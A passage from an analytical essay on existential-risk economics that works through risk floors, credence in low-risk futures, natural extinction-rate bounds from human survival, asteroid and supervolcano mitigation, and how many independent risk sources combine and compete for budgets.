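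Weitzman concluded that policy should lean towards what would be best if the lowest rate were the true one. Ord similarly says in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, that people should discount the distant future as if they lived in the safest world they find plausible.

### What a safety project is worth on different risk paths

The value of a particular project depends on more than the expected length of the future. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán calculated the value of a project under several combinations of assumptions about risk and value. The model multiplies the value of each year by the chance of surviving to it, and assumes that a project lowers the yearly risk by some fraction for a set time.

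In one worked example, the risk of extinction is 0.2229% a year for the first century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year afterwards. The universe ends after 10,000 years. A project that halves the risk for the first five years raises the expected length of the future from about 5,117 years to 5,145, so it is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's.

The main results cover four risk paths. Risk can stay constant, fall to a low level after one dangerous period (the time of perils) or after each of two, or decay exponentially towards a floor. The value of each year can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or rise along an S-shaped curve to a limit. The table gives the value of a project that cuts risk by 0.01% of its level for five years, measured in years of the world at its present value.

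| Risk path | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Growth to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Decay to a floor | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The highest figure is about 110 million times the lowest. Adding a second dangerous period lowers the value by less than a fifth, and making the project's effect last 50 years instead of five multiplies every figure by about ten. Muñoz Morán doubts that effects often last longer than that. The report also proves that the value of the future is finite on all these growth paths if the risk settles at any level above zero.

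Muñoz Morán does not say how likely each case is, leaving that to later work. If a reader who expects cubic growth gives 99% probability to constant risk and 1% to the time of perils, the project is worth about 546 years, of which only a third of a year comes from the constant-risk case. In a discussion of the report, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, one commenter made the same general point, that even a low credence in low long-run risk can produce huge expected values.

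The report's safe period may not be very safe. In the worked example, the risk is still 0.01% a year, or 1% a century, and the time-of-perils row fits about the same level. If the later floor were 0.0001% a century, the project's value in the constant-value column would rise from 0.009 years to about 89 years. But the calculations behind the table stop after 120,000 years, so they would include only about 0.1 years of that value.

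### How much credence a low floor deserves

Nearly all of the expected length of the future comes from the small credence in the lowest floor. If that credence fell from 1% to 0.1% in the three-floor example, the expected future would shrink from 10,990 centuries to about 2,000. With a credence of one in a million, the lowest floor would account for only one century. Adding a fourth floor of one in 100 million to the original example, with a credence of 1 in 10,000, would contribute another 10,000 centuries.

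Weitzman showed in a later paper, *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, that an infinitesimal probability of a rate of impatience near zero can make the expected losses from climate change approach infinity. Similarly, if someone spreads credence evenly over every floor from 0 to 1% a century, the expected future is infinitely long. But if humanity could last at most a billion years, the same credences would give an expected future of only about 1,200 centuries.

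How someone spreads credence over the low floors matters more. Suppose the floor lies somewhere between 0.0001% and 1% a century. Spreading credence evenly over that range gives an expected future of about 920 centuries. Spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a floor between 0.0001% and 0.001% is as likely as one between 0.1% and 1%, gives about 109,000 centuries. Both spreads can represent ignorance about the floor, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. Because the mere possibility of a low floor can support almost any answer, a low floor needs evidence in its favour.

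Thorstad made a similar demand in reply to readers. He granted that a one-in-a-million credence in a strong version of the time of perils would make safety work astronomically valuable on many assumptions. But he thought most people would give the hypothesis less than that before hearing any argument for it, perhaps less than one in a billion, because few quantities in nature rise, drop almost to nothing and then stay there for ever. One reader answered that the alternative is also strange, since a risk that was tiny for most of human history would have to shoot up and then stay high permanently.

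*Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgement. Estimates for roughly the same possibility range from below one in a million to above one in two. This gap could account for most of the disagreement about the value of safety work, and no measurement has narrowed it.

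Thorstad also raised the possibility that risk falls but occasionally rises again. If risk returned to 20% in one century out of a thousand, a civilisation with a floor of 0.0001% would last about 5,000 centuries on average instead of a million.

### When low floors go with low risk today

Safety work is most valuable when risk is high now but will later fall to a low floor, and these two conditions may rarely occur together. A world with competent institutions might have both low risk now and a low floor, while a world that is dangerous now might stay dangerous. The table applies the time-of-perils formula, f·r/m, to a 10% cut in this century's risk. It uses the same three floors as before but assumes that present risk is lower where the floor is lower.

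| Later floor per century | Credence | Risk this century | Value of a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 20% | 2 centuries |
| 0.01% | 9% | 2% | 20 centuries |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 0.1% | 100 centuries |

The cut is worth 4.6 centuries when weighted by the credences. Calculating its value from the average present risk (18%) and the expected future (10,990 centuries) instead gives 200 centuries, about 43 times too many. This estimate is too high because it combines the danger in one set of worlds with the long future in another.

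The connection could also run the other way, with present risk high in worlds where the floor later becomes low. Several people in this debate think that building AI may be the greatest danger of this century, but that well-controlled AI could protect humanity from most other dangers. If the lowest-floor worlds in the table had a 20% risk now, they alone would make the cut worth 200 centuries.

Ng found that a higher chance of extinction can make people either more or less willing to reduce it. He compares this to a house in danger of burning down. As the danger grows, redecorating makes less sense and clearing a firebreak makes more sense.

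### Rules that give less weight to unlikely futures

Expected value is only one way to decide under uncertainty. The philosopher Christian Tarsney found that a very small credence in favourable conditions is enough to make work on the far future the better choice, but only if the person choosing is willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs (a commenter quotes the passage under *The discount rate is not zero*). Other decision rules give much shorter futures in the three-floor example.

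| Rule | Length of future to plan for |
|---|---|
| Expected length | 10,990 centuries |
| Ignore any floor with a credence below 2% | 1,000 centuries |
| Average the orders of magnitude | about 170 centuries |
| Assume the highest floor | 100 centuries |
| Take the length that half of histories reach | 81 centuries |

The result of ignoring unlikely floors depends on how the possibilities are divided. If someone split the 9% case into nine slightly different floors of 1% each, the rule would discard all of them, though nothing about the world would have changed. The other cautious rules avoid this problem, but under them the difference between 10,000 centuries and a million matters little or not at all.

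Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that a 1% chance of the lowest floor is not minuscule, and 5% or 10% even less so. But a project also has to make the difference between extinction and survival. If it lowers this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points, the chance that it saves a civilisation with the lowest floor is 0.1% of 1%, or 1 in 100,000. If the present risk is independent of the floor, the project is worth about 11 centuries, and 10 of them depend on that chance.

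## How low natural risk is, and whether spending can lower it

Only natural hazards have a record long enough to give evidence of a low floor, because how long humans have survived limits how dangerous they can be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to calculate the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year that earlier sections took as a natural floor, along with several weaker limits.

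### What the record of survival rules out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant natural hazard, μ, which gives a species a chance e^(−μt) of lasting t years. They treat this chance as the likelihood of μ, a measure of how well that hazard explains why a species has lasted t years. They compare each hazard with one of 1 in 100 million a year, which makes 200,000 years of survival almost certain, so the relative likelihood of μ is about e^(−μt). It is 10% when μ = 2.3/t and one in a million when μ = 13.8/t.

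The value of t comes from fossil and genetic evidence. The oldest bones of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, which the paper rounds to 200,000. At a hazard of 1 in 87,000 a year, the cumulative risk is 2.3 and the chance of surviving that long is 10%. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the cumulative risk is 14.3 and the chance is about 1 in 1.6 million. The table gives the limits for other starting points, converted from the paper's rates.

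| Starting point | Years survived | Hazard with 10% relative likelihood | 1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 128,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

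The limit in the bottom row depends on modern humans facing no more natural danger than their ancestors did. The genus also survived while several of its species died out. The median species among humans and their extinct relatives lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction risk was constant, those lifespans imply yearly rates of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. The highest estimate for mammals is 1 in 560,000, slightly above the tightest limit of 1 in 870,000. These comparisons suggest that this limit may be close to the historical extinction rate rather than far above it. However, some of the extinct human relatives probably died out because our ancestors competed with them, and modern humans are protected by their numbers, wide range and varied diet.

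The limits in the table are upper bounds, and a best estimate from the same evidence would be lower. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2022) quotes a standard formula for the probability of a failure that has never happened, 1/(3n), where n is the number of periods without one. For 200,000 years, it gives 1 in 600,000 a year. Someone who started with credence spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million a year, and updated on the same 200,000 years would have an average estimate of about 1 in 1.1 million a year.

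### Whether survivors can learn from having survived

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that history looks safer than it was because nobody can find evidence of their own extinction. Suppose that 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and that the inhabitants survive one only 10% of the time. Eruptions strike 500 planets and leave survivors on 50. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their record. The true chance is 5.5 times higher. This ratio grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier, so Ćirković and colleagues put no confidence in historical estimates of events that would certainly cause extinction.

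Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this could distort their limits. They assumed that humans could study their own past only after a further step, such as language or science, which came at a random time. When the hazard is high, most of the few lineages that reach the step reach it early, so their scientists find a short past. If the hazard is 1 in 1,000 a year and the step takes a million years on average, the survivors typically reach it after about 1,000 years. A past of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against a high hazard. At worst, this model weakens the 10% limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

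The limits fail completely only if the step takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years and can never come sooner, because every observer would then find a past at least that long, however high the hazard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call this implausible. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million), and they doubt that science was less likely than that to develop early. The timing also seems to have varied a great deal, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

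Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the limits never needed a correction. He imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's past and whose existence doesn't depend on it. She would count humanity's long survival as ordinary evidence that the hazard is low. A human who knows the same facts has the same evidence, except that he also knows "I am the human", which is irrelevant to how often volcanoes erupt.

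Thomas also identifies an error in the mathematics. The corrected calculation takes it for granted that humans became observers, and then asks what their long survival adds. But becoming observers is itself evidence of a low hazard, because few lineages get that far when the hazard is high. The full evidence is that humans have lasted 200,000 years and have already become observers. Its likelihood is

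F(t) × e^(−μt),

where F(t) is the chance that a lineage which has lasted t years has become observers by then. F(t) does not depend on μ, so it cancels whenever two hazards are compared. The original limits then stand, even if the step takes a fixed time.

In a forum thread that Rose (2024) opened on Thomas's paper, Trammell gave the example of someone who thinks the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. After surviving one year, they should lower their credence in the higher risk to 36%, exactly as they would for a risk that threatened nobody. Lukas Finnveden showed that with two inhabited planets, one theory of how to reason about one's place among observers gives 38.5% instead. Trammell replied that the difference comes from a separate puzzle about whether people should expect to live in a world with few inhabitants. Either way, the difference is far too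 small to make a high natural risk plausible.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that, in most plausible cases, accounting for the selection effect shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves at least millions of years. He worries more that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could trigger it.

### Whether the record applies to modern societies

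Baum accepts the arithmetic but doubts that it applies to people who depend on power grids and world trade. The harm from a natural event depends on the event, who is exposed to it and how vulnerable they are. Asteroids strike about as often as they did in the Stone Age, but exposure and vulnerability have changed. A solar storm that hunter-gatherers would barely have noticed could cut off electricity across continents, and air travel could spread a disease that would once have died out where it began.

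Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that their limits cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, but reply that the limits still show how much modern conditions would have to matter. For a natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern life would need to have made such diseases 14 to 870 times as dangerous, depending on the limit used, and most of that risk would then be man-made.

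The objection is stronger for catastrophes that leave survivors. A collapse from which humanity never recovers is also an existential catastrophe, and civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years. Over that period the 10% limit is 1 in 4,300 a year, 200 times weaker than the limit from the genus *Homo*. If one collapse in ten were permanent, the limit for permanent collapse would be 1 in 43,000. A weak limit mostly reflects a short record, so it is not evidence that the danger is high. Baum's formula gives about 1 in 230 a year for nuclear weapons because the record is only 77 years without a catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord think survivors would very probably recover, while Baum is less optimistic, and nobody has good evidence either way.

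### Ord's estimates for separate hazards

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each natural hazard would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. The table lists his estimates beside the event frequencies that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, converted to chances per century.

| Hazard | Chance of a large event per century | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe |
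|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 60,000 (asteroids of 5 km or more) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 630,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All natural hazards | | 1 in 10,000 |

The limit from the genus *Homo* is 1 in 8,700 per century, just above Ord's total, so the two figures are consistent. But Ord helped calculate the limit, so they are not independent. He also warned readers that his numbers give only the right order of magnitude, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

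By his estimates, supervolcanoes account for about 99% of the natural risk and asteroids for about 1%. Governments have done far more about asteroids than about supervolcanoes, but removing the remaining asteroid risk would hardly change the total natural risk.

### What surveys can remove

By August 2025, astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, about 95% of the estimated total, and thought about 50 remained, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). *NASA Warns 15,000 Medium Near-Earth Asteroids Remain Untracked*, a Particle.news digest from early 2026, gives a count of 876, so astronomers found two more in about half a year.

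An asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. If all 924 objects are equally dangerous, the 50 unknown ones together pose a risk of about 1 in 92,000 per century. Each discovery then lowers the risk by the same amount, about 1 in 4.6 million per century, if the object turns out to be on a safe course.

Returns fall because each further object is harder to find. If each year of searching finds a fixed fraction of the undiscovered objects, repeating the effort that found the first 874 would find about 47 of the last 50, so each discovery would cost over 18 times as much. The actual cost is probably higher, because the remaining objects are likely to be faint or seldom near the Earth.

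On Chevalier's figures, US spending of about $3 billion on asteroid defence comes to $250 million for each one-in-a-million cut in the risk over ten years. The 50 undiscovered asteroids carry a risk of only about 1.1 in a million over ten years. If another $3 billion found them all, each one-in-a-million cut would cost about $2.8 billion.

Smaller asteroids are much more numerous. By August 2025, NASA had counted 11,373 objects more than 140 metres across, with an estimated 14,000 still to find. By early 2026 the count was 11,493. At that pace, finding the rest would take about 60 years. Dark objects are especially hard for optical telescopes to spot, so NASA plans to launch an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, in 2027. This search may be worth the money for the cities it could save, but it does little to reduce extinction risk, because asteroids of this size cause regional damage.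 EarthSky puts the threshold for global effects at about a kilometre. Ord thinks astronomers have probably found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 kilometres across, and none of them will hit Earth this century.

The rising number of discoveries is therefore a poor measure of safety. Sky at Night Magazine's *We've now found 40,000 asteroids that could pose a threat to Earth* reports that astronomers found about a quarter of the 40,000 known near-Earth asteroids in three years, but the count of large ones rose by two in six months of a recent year. Some of the smallest will always escape detection. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) notes that two of the three closest near misses detected so far happened in 2025, both within 500 kilometres of the Earth's surface.

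Long-period comets limit how far surveys can reduce impact risk. They take more than 200 years, and sometimes millions, to orbit the Sun, so most of those that will threaten the Earth are now too distant to see. Astronomers usually discover them only months or a few years before they pass. ESA's *Newsletter February 2026* (2026) listed 40,792 near-Earth asteroids and only 124 comets. If long-period comets made up 1% of the original impact risk, a perfect asteroid catalogue would still leave that 1%. Risk would fall steeply with early spending on surveys and then level off at that floor.

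### What deflection adds

Asteroid surveys show whether an asteroid is due to hit the Earth in the next century or so, and the results so far are reassuring. But surveys don't change how often asteroids hit. Over a million years, large ones will still come, and only deflection can lower that long-run hazard.

In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small moon of a larger asteroid, at about 14,000 miles an hour. The collision changed the moon's orbit (Aliyeva, 2026, *NASA estimated all asteroids surrounding Earth*), which showed that deflection can work on a body about 160 metres across. A 5-kilometre asteroid would weigh about 30,000 times as much, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that NASA has no deflection system ready for use.

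Early warning makes deflection much easier. Changing an asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres a second moves it about 6,300 kilometres in ten years, roughly the radius of the Earth. With one year's warning, the change in speed would have to be ten times as large. Surveys therefore make deflection more useful, whereas each pandemic measure in Shulman and Thornley's example reduces the benefit of the others. A long-period comet is massive and gives little warning, so deflecting one would require powerful spacecraft on standby.

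Someone could also misuse standby spacecraft to push an asteroid towards the Earth, as Ord fears. If Ord's estimate of the natural impact risk, 1 in 1,000,000 per century, is right, such a system would be worth having only if its risk of catastrophic misuse were lower than that.

### Eruptions and exploding stars

Nobody can stop a supervolcanic eruption, which throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. Spending can only make an eruption less deadly, so its benefit depends on how deadly the eruption would otherwise be. Estimates of how often these eruptions happen range from once in 17,000 years to once in 1.1 million years. Ord's figure implies that about 1 eruption in 60 would cause an existential catastrophe if the higher frequency is right, and that almost every eruption would if the lower one is.

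The higher frequency means modern humans have lived through about 12 such eruptions. To stay within the limit on extinction risk implied by the survival of the genus *Homo*, each would need to have less than about a 2% chance of causing extinction. The worst eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, may have greatly reduced the human population, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

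The main danger to distant survivors is hunger, because volcanic gases can block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Food reserves and refuges would help them survive. Suppose, for illustration, that harvests fail for three years on average and that longer failures are exponentially rarer. Stocks for one year would then prevent 28% of the famines, stocks for three years 63%, and stocks for nine years 95%. Each extra year of food costs about the same but prevents fewer famines than the one before. Returns therefore fall exponentially, and risk would have a floor only if some eruptions were too severe for any reserve.

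Stellar explosions are so rare that protection would remove very little risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list about one nearby supernova every 100 million years and one dangerous gamma-ray burst (an intense beam of radiation from a distant explosion) every 170 million. Refuges might keep some people alive, but by Ord's estimates, even complete protection from stellar explosions would lower total natural risk by 1 part in 100,000.

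No refuge could help if the vacuum collapsed, meaning that space itself fell into a lower energy state. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a 2005 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom, notes that the change would spread at the speed of light. They looked for a limit on such events that did not depend on humanity's survival, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite their work for a rate below one in a billion years. This is the clearest case of a true floor among the natural hazards here, and its limit is about a thousand times lower than the one from the genus *Homo*.

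### The brightening Sun

All these calculations assume that natural hazards stay constant, but the Sun grows brighter as it ages. Baum estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for roughly another billion years before it gets too hot. For a civilisation that stays on an unprotected Earth, catastrophe will eventually become certain, however low the natural risk is before then.

If the floor is 1 in 870,000 a year, a billion-year limit on humanity's future hardly matters, because humanity would almost certainly have died out long before reaching it. The limit matters only for floors so low that humanity could last about a billion years. With a constant annual hazard m and a limit of T years, the average future is (1 − e^(−mT))/m years. At a hazard of 1 in 100 million a year, the average is about 100 million years with or without the limit. At 1 in 10 billion a year, the limit cuts the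 average from 10 billion years to about 950 million.

This weakens part of the argument from uncertainty. An earlier example included, with a credence of 1 in 10,000, an extra floor of one in 100 million per century, which is the same as one in 10 billion a year. Without a deadline, that possibility added 10,000 centuries to the expected future, but with the Sun's deadline it adds only about 950. Baum notes that a future civilisation might extend the deadline by shading the Earth or moving it further from the Sun, though leaving for other planets may be easier.

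### How much a natural floor can decide

The table uses the formula from the section on lasting floors to value a project that cuts a 20% risk this century by a tenth. It assumes only the natural hazard remains afterwards. The first four rows use upper limits on the hazard, so their values are minimums.

| Natural hazard per year | Per century | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,300 (limit for any collapse of civilisation) | 1 in 43 | 0.9 centuries |
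| 1 in 14,000 (near-certain limit, *Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 140 | 2.8 centuries |
| 1 in 87,000 (10% limit, *Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 870 | 17 centuries |
| 1 in 870,000 (10% limit, genus *Homo*) | 1 in 8,700 | 174 centuries |
| 1 in 1 million (Ord) | 1 in 10,000 | 200 centuries |

Even in the first row, which treats every collapse as permanent, the project is worth about nine times as much as in Thorstad's case of a constant 20% risk. Natural risk alone therefore cannot justify his low valuation of safety work, which requires a large and lasting risk from human activity. But a floor of natural risk is enough to rule out permanent survival in the growth model, and the project's value in the table varies about 200-fold depending on which limit is used.

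Man-made extinction risk in a single year can exceed the upper limits on natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two. If 1 nuclear war in 1,000 caused human extinction, the lower estimate would imply a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, about 290 times the limit on annual natural risk inferred from how long the genus *Homo* has survived.

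Lowering the natural floor could still be very valuable later. For a civilisation that had removed every other danger, halving an annual hazard of 1 in 870,000 would double its average future to 1.74 million years. But waiting a century to do so would add at most about a 1 in 17,000 chance of catastrophe, so this work can wait until humanity has reduced the larger dangers it has created.

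## Why many separate sources of risk add up to a floor

A very low natural floor does not make the total floor low. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, AI systems and technologies that don't exist yet may each have a floor of their own, and humanity has to escape all of them. If the sources are independent, the chance of surviving them all for t centuries is the product of the separate chances:

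e^(−m₁t) × e^(−m₂t) × … = e^(−(m₁ + m₂ + …)t).

The total risk floor is therefore the sum of the floors for each source. Ten sources with a floor of 0.5% a century each give a total of 5% a century. At that rate humanity would last 20 centuries on average, compared with 200 if it faced only one of these sources. Each source might look like a solved problem, because a programme that cut its risk from 10% a century to 0.5% would have removed 95% of it. But ten such successes would still leave a 5% risk every century.

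Health economists add up risks in the same way for people who could die of several diseases. Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment Under Competing Mortality Risks*, notes that when the hazards are constant and independent, life expectancy is one divided by their sum. Life expectancy is therefore always shorter than it would be if the deadliest cause were the only one.

Having many sources also makes risk more expensive to reduce, even when no source has a floor. Suppose each unit of spending halves the risk from one source. Ten units spent on a single source cut its risk about a thousandfold. If the same total risk is split equally among ten sources, each gets one unit, and the total only halves. This assumes that halving a small danger costs as much as halving a large one. If the cost is instead proportional to the danger's size, splitting the risk makes no difference.

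### How other dangers limit the gain from solving one

If one danger carries a risk of 10% a century and all others add up to 1%, removing that danger for good lengthens the average future from 9 centuries to 100. If the others add up to 5%, removing it lengthens the average future only from 7 centuries to 20. Chang shows that a 1% cut in one hazard lengthens life by 1% times that hazard's share of the total, so in a world with many comparable dangers, progress on any one of them achieves little.

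Cancer caused nearly 18% of American deaths, but the demographer Nathan Keyfitz calculated in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* (1977) that eliminating it would add only about 2.3 years, or 3%, to the life expectancy of American men. Most of those saved would be old and would die fairly soon of something else, such as heart disease.

If a civilisation faced constant hazards, removing 18% of its total hazard would lengthen its average future by 22%. Humans gain much less from a similar reduction because their death rates climb steeply with age. Keyfitz shows that cutting all death rates by 1% would lengthen life by 1% if the rates were constant, but the gain for American men was only about 0.2%.

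His result applies more closely to a civilisation whose floor rises with its technology. If the floor grows by 2% a year, as in the earlier example, halving it at every date would add only 35 years to the time it takes for half of all histories to end, because the floor doubles in that time.

The limit on what removing one risk can achieve also has a more hopeful side. Suppose a civilisation could remove the ten risks of 0.5% after all, and did so one at a time.

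| Sources already removed | Risk that remains, per century | Average future | Gain from removing one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20 centuries | 2.2 centuries |
| 5 | 2.5% | 40 centuries | 10 centuries |
| 8 | 1% | 100 centuries | 100 centuries |
| 9 | 0.5% | 200 centuries | no limit |

Removing each source of risk makes removing the next more valuable. A funder who judged the first project alone might reject it because it would gain only 2.2 centuries, even though all ten projects together would end the danger. The effect is small for a planner who discounts the future at 2% a year, to whom removing the last source is worth only about 5% more than removing the first.

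Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, made a similar argument about health programmes. People who expect to survive one disease have more reason to protect themselves against others, so a measles or malaria programme may save lives beyond its direct medical effect. Organisations usually judge such programmes by their effect on the target disease, which leaves out this benefit. The working-paper version, *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions* (1995), supports the argument with data on tetanus vaccination for newborns under a World Health Organization programme.

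Chang accepts that protection against different diseases may be complementary but rejects part of the reasoning. If people knew exactly when each disease would kill them, they would try to equalise the dates, because postponing one death beyond the others would be wasteful. When the dates are uncertain, reducing any hazard helps. Chang also points out that people who spend more on every kind of protection have less left to live on, and unless the kinds of protection reinforce one another strongly, spending more on one can mean spending less on another.

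### Splitting a fixed budget

If a government has a fixed sum to spend on safety and the hazards are independent, it should minimise the total risk by splitting the money so that the last pound spent on each hazard removes the same amount of risk.

Chang considers a case where each hazard is inversely proportional to the money spent on reducing it. Spending on each hazard should then be proportional to the hazard that remains. For example, suppose the hazards are 9%/x and 1%/y a century, where x and y are the amounts spent, and the budget is 4 units. The best split is 3 units on the first hazard and 1 on the second, which leaves hazards of 3% and 1% a century.

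| Split | Spending on the larger danger | Spending on the smaller danger | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending | 2 | 2 | 5% |
| Equal remaining risks | 3.6 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Best split | 3 | 1 | 4% |

The larger danger gets three times as much money and remains three times as risky. Adding a floor of 6% a century to the larger danger raises the total risk to 10% but doesn't change the best split, because spending can't affect the floor. The size of a danger is therefore a poor guide to how much money it should get. Even the largest danger may deserve little extra money if most of its risk is floor.

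Keyfitz uses a similar rule to choose between medical research projects. He multiplies the share of a disease that each project would eliminate by the disease's effect on life expectancy, and picks the project with the larger product. Applying this rule to existential risks would require knowing what share of each risk a given sum would eliminate, which nobody knows.

### Why safety projects can't be judged one at a time

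When the budget is not fixed, projects compete for money that people would otherwise consume. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models a society that faces several kinds of disaster, such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate catastrophe. Each kind strikes at random, possibly many times, and each strike permanently lowers consumption by some fraction. The society can eliminate any one kind by permanently giving up a fixed share of consumption.

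Their simplest example has two dates, now and later. Two disasters are certain to strike before the later date, and each will halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption at both dates. If the curvature of utility is 2, people would give up as much as 40% to prevent either disaster, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But people do best if they prevent exactly one, because once they have paid for it, preventing the second is worth 33% of their remaining consumption, which is less than its cost of 35%.

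For the general case, Martin and Pindyck translate costs and benefits into utility. Let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up to be rid of a disaster, τ the share that it would cost, and γ the curvature of utility. Then

B = (1 − w)^(1 − γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − γ) − 1.

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the B's) / (product of the (1 + K)'s).

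The benefits of preventing several disasters add while the costs multiply, so each additional project needs a larger benefit relative to its cost to be worthwhile. In one example, γ is 2 and there are three disasters. Preventing disaster 1 is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Preventing either disaster 2 or 3 is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth.

| Disasters prevented | Score |
|---|---|
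| None | 1.00 |
| Disaster 2 alone | 1.28 |
| Disaster 1 alone | 1.33 |
| Disasters 1 and 2 | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Disasters 2 and 3 | 1.41 |

If people can prevent only one disaster, Disaster 1 is the best choice, but it does not belong in the best set. Starting with the most valuable project and then looking for the next one would therefore miss that set.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers: a major virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. At a γ of 2, the benefits of preventing each one alone add up to 46% of consumption, but preventing all seven is worth only 34%. The best policy then prevents all but earthquakes and climate catastrophe. At a γ of 4, the best policy prevents climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call their estimates speculative and largely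 illustrative.

In Martin and Pindyck's model, a risk floor is an extra disaster that no policy can prevent. This background risk raises the value of preventing any one disaster, because other disasters make people poorer, and poorer people suffer more from each further loss. In the two-disaster example, a project is worth 40%, but would be worth 33% if the other disaster did not exist. Background risk instead lowers the value of preventing extinction, because extinction leaves nobody to suffer a further loss. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also note that in Martin and Pindyck's model, growing richer does not change the share of consumption that people would give up, so the model cannot produce the rise and fall in risk on which the growth argument depends.

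Spending on one extinction risk still leaves less consumption to give up for the others. In Jones's baseline, a planner spends 15.8% of GDP a year on one danger with a 1% risk. A planner who judged ten such dangers separately would set spending at 158% of GDP. By the same formulas, a planner who considers them together spends about 4% on each, or 41% in all, and removes about a quarter of the removable risk instead of two-thirds. If the units in Jones's model were corrected, spending anything on dangers this small would not be worthwhile, so the example shows only how the dangers compete. With many dangers, a planner leaves more of the removable risk in place, in addition to the sum of the floors.

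### New technologies as repeated draws

The number of sources may also grow. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, Jones supposes that almost all new ideas are beneficial but each carries a tiny chance of causing massive loss of life. He asks whether a society should keep discovering things for ever or stop once it is rich enough. Under many common assumptions about utility, including the logarithmic form, safety eventually matters more than growth, and the best rate of growth is sometimes zero. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, also uses Russian roulette to describe any choice that promises great benefits but might destroy civilisation, and cites nuclear weapons as a precedent.

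A simple version, using the growth model's utility function with γ at 1.5, shows why a planner eventually stops accepting new ideas. Each idea raises everyone's consumption by 1% for ever and has a probability π of killing everyone. At 2024 consumption, the planner accepts the idea if π is below 1 in 400. When people are a hundred times richer, the planner accepts it only if π is below about 1 in 5,800, because an extra 1% is worth less and people have slightly more to lose. If π is always 1 in 1,000, the planner stops when consumption reaches four times its 2024 level, after about 140 ideas that together carry a 13% chance of extinction. The discount rate has no effect because the gain and the loss both last for ever.

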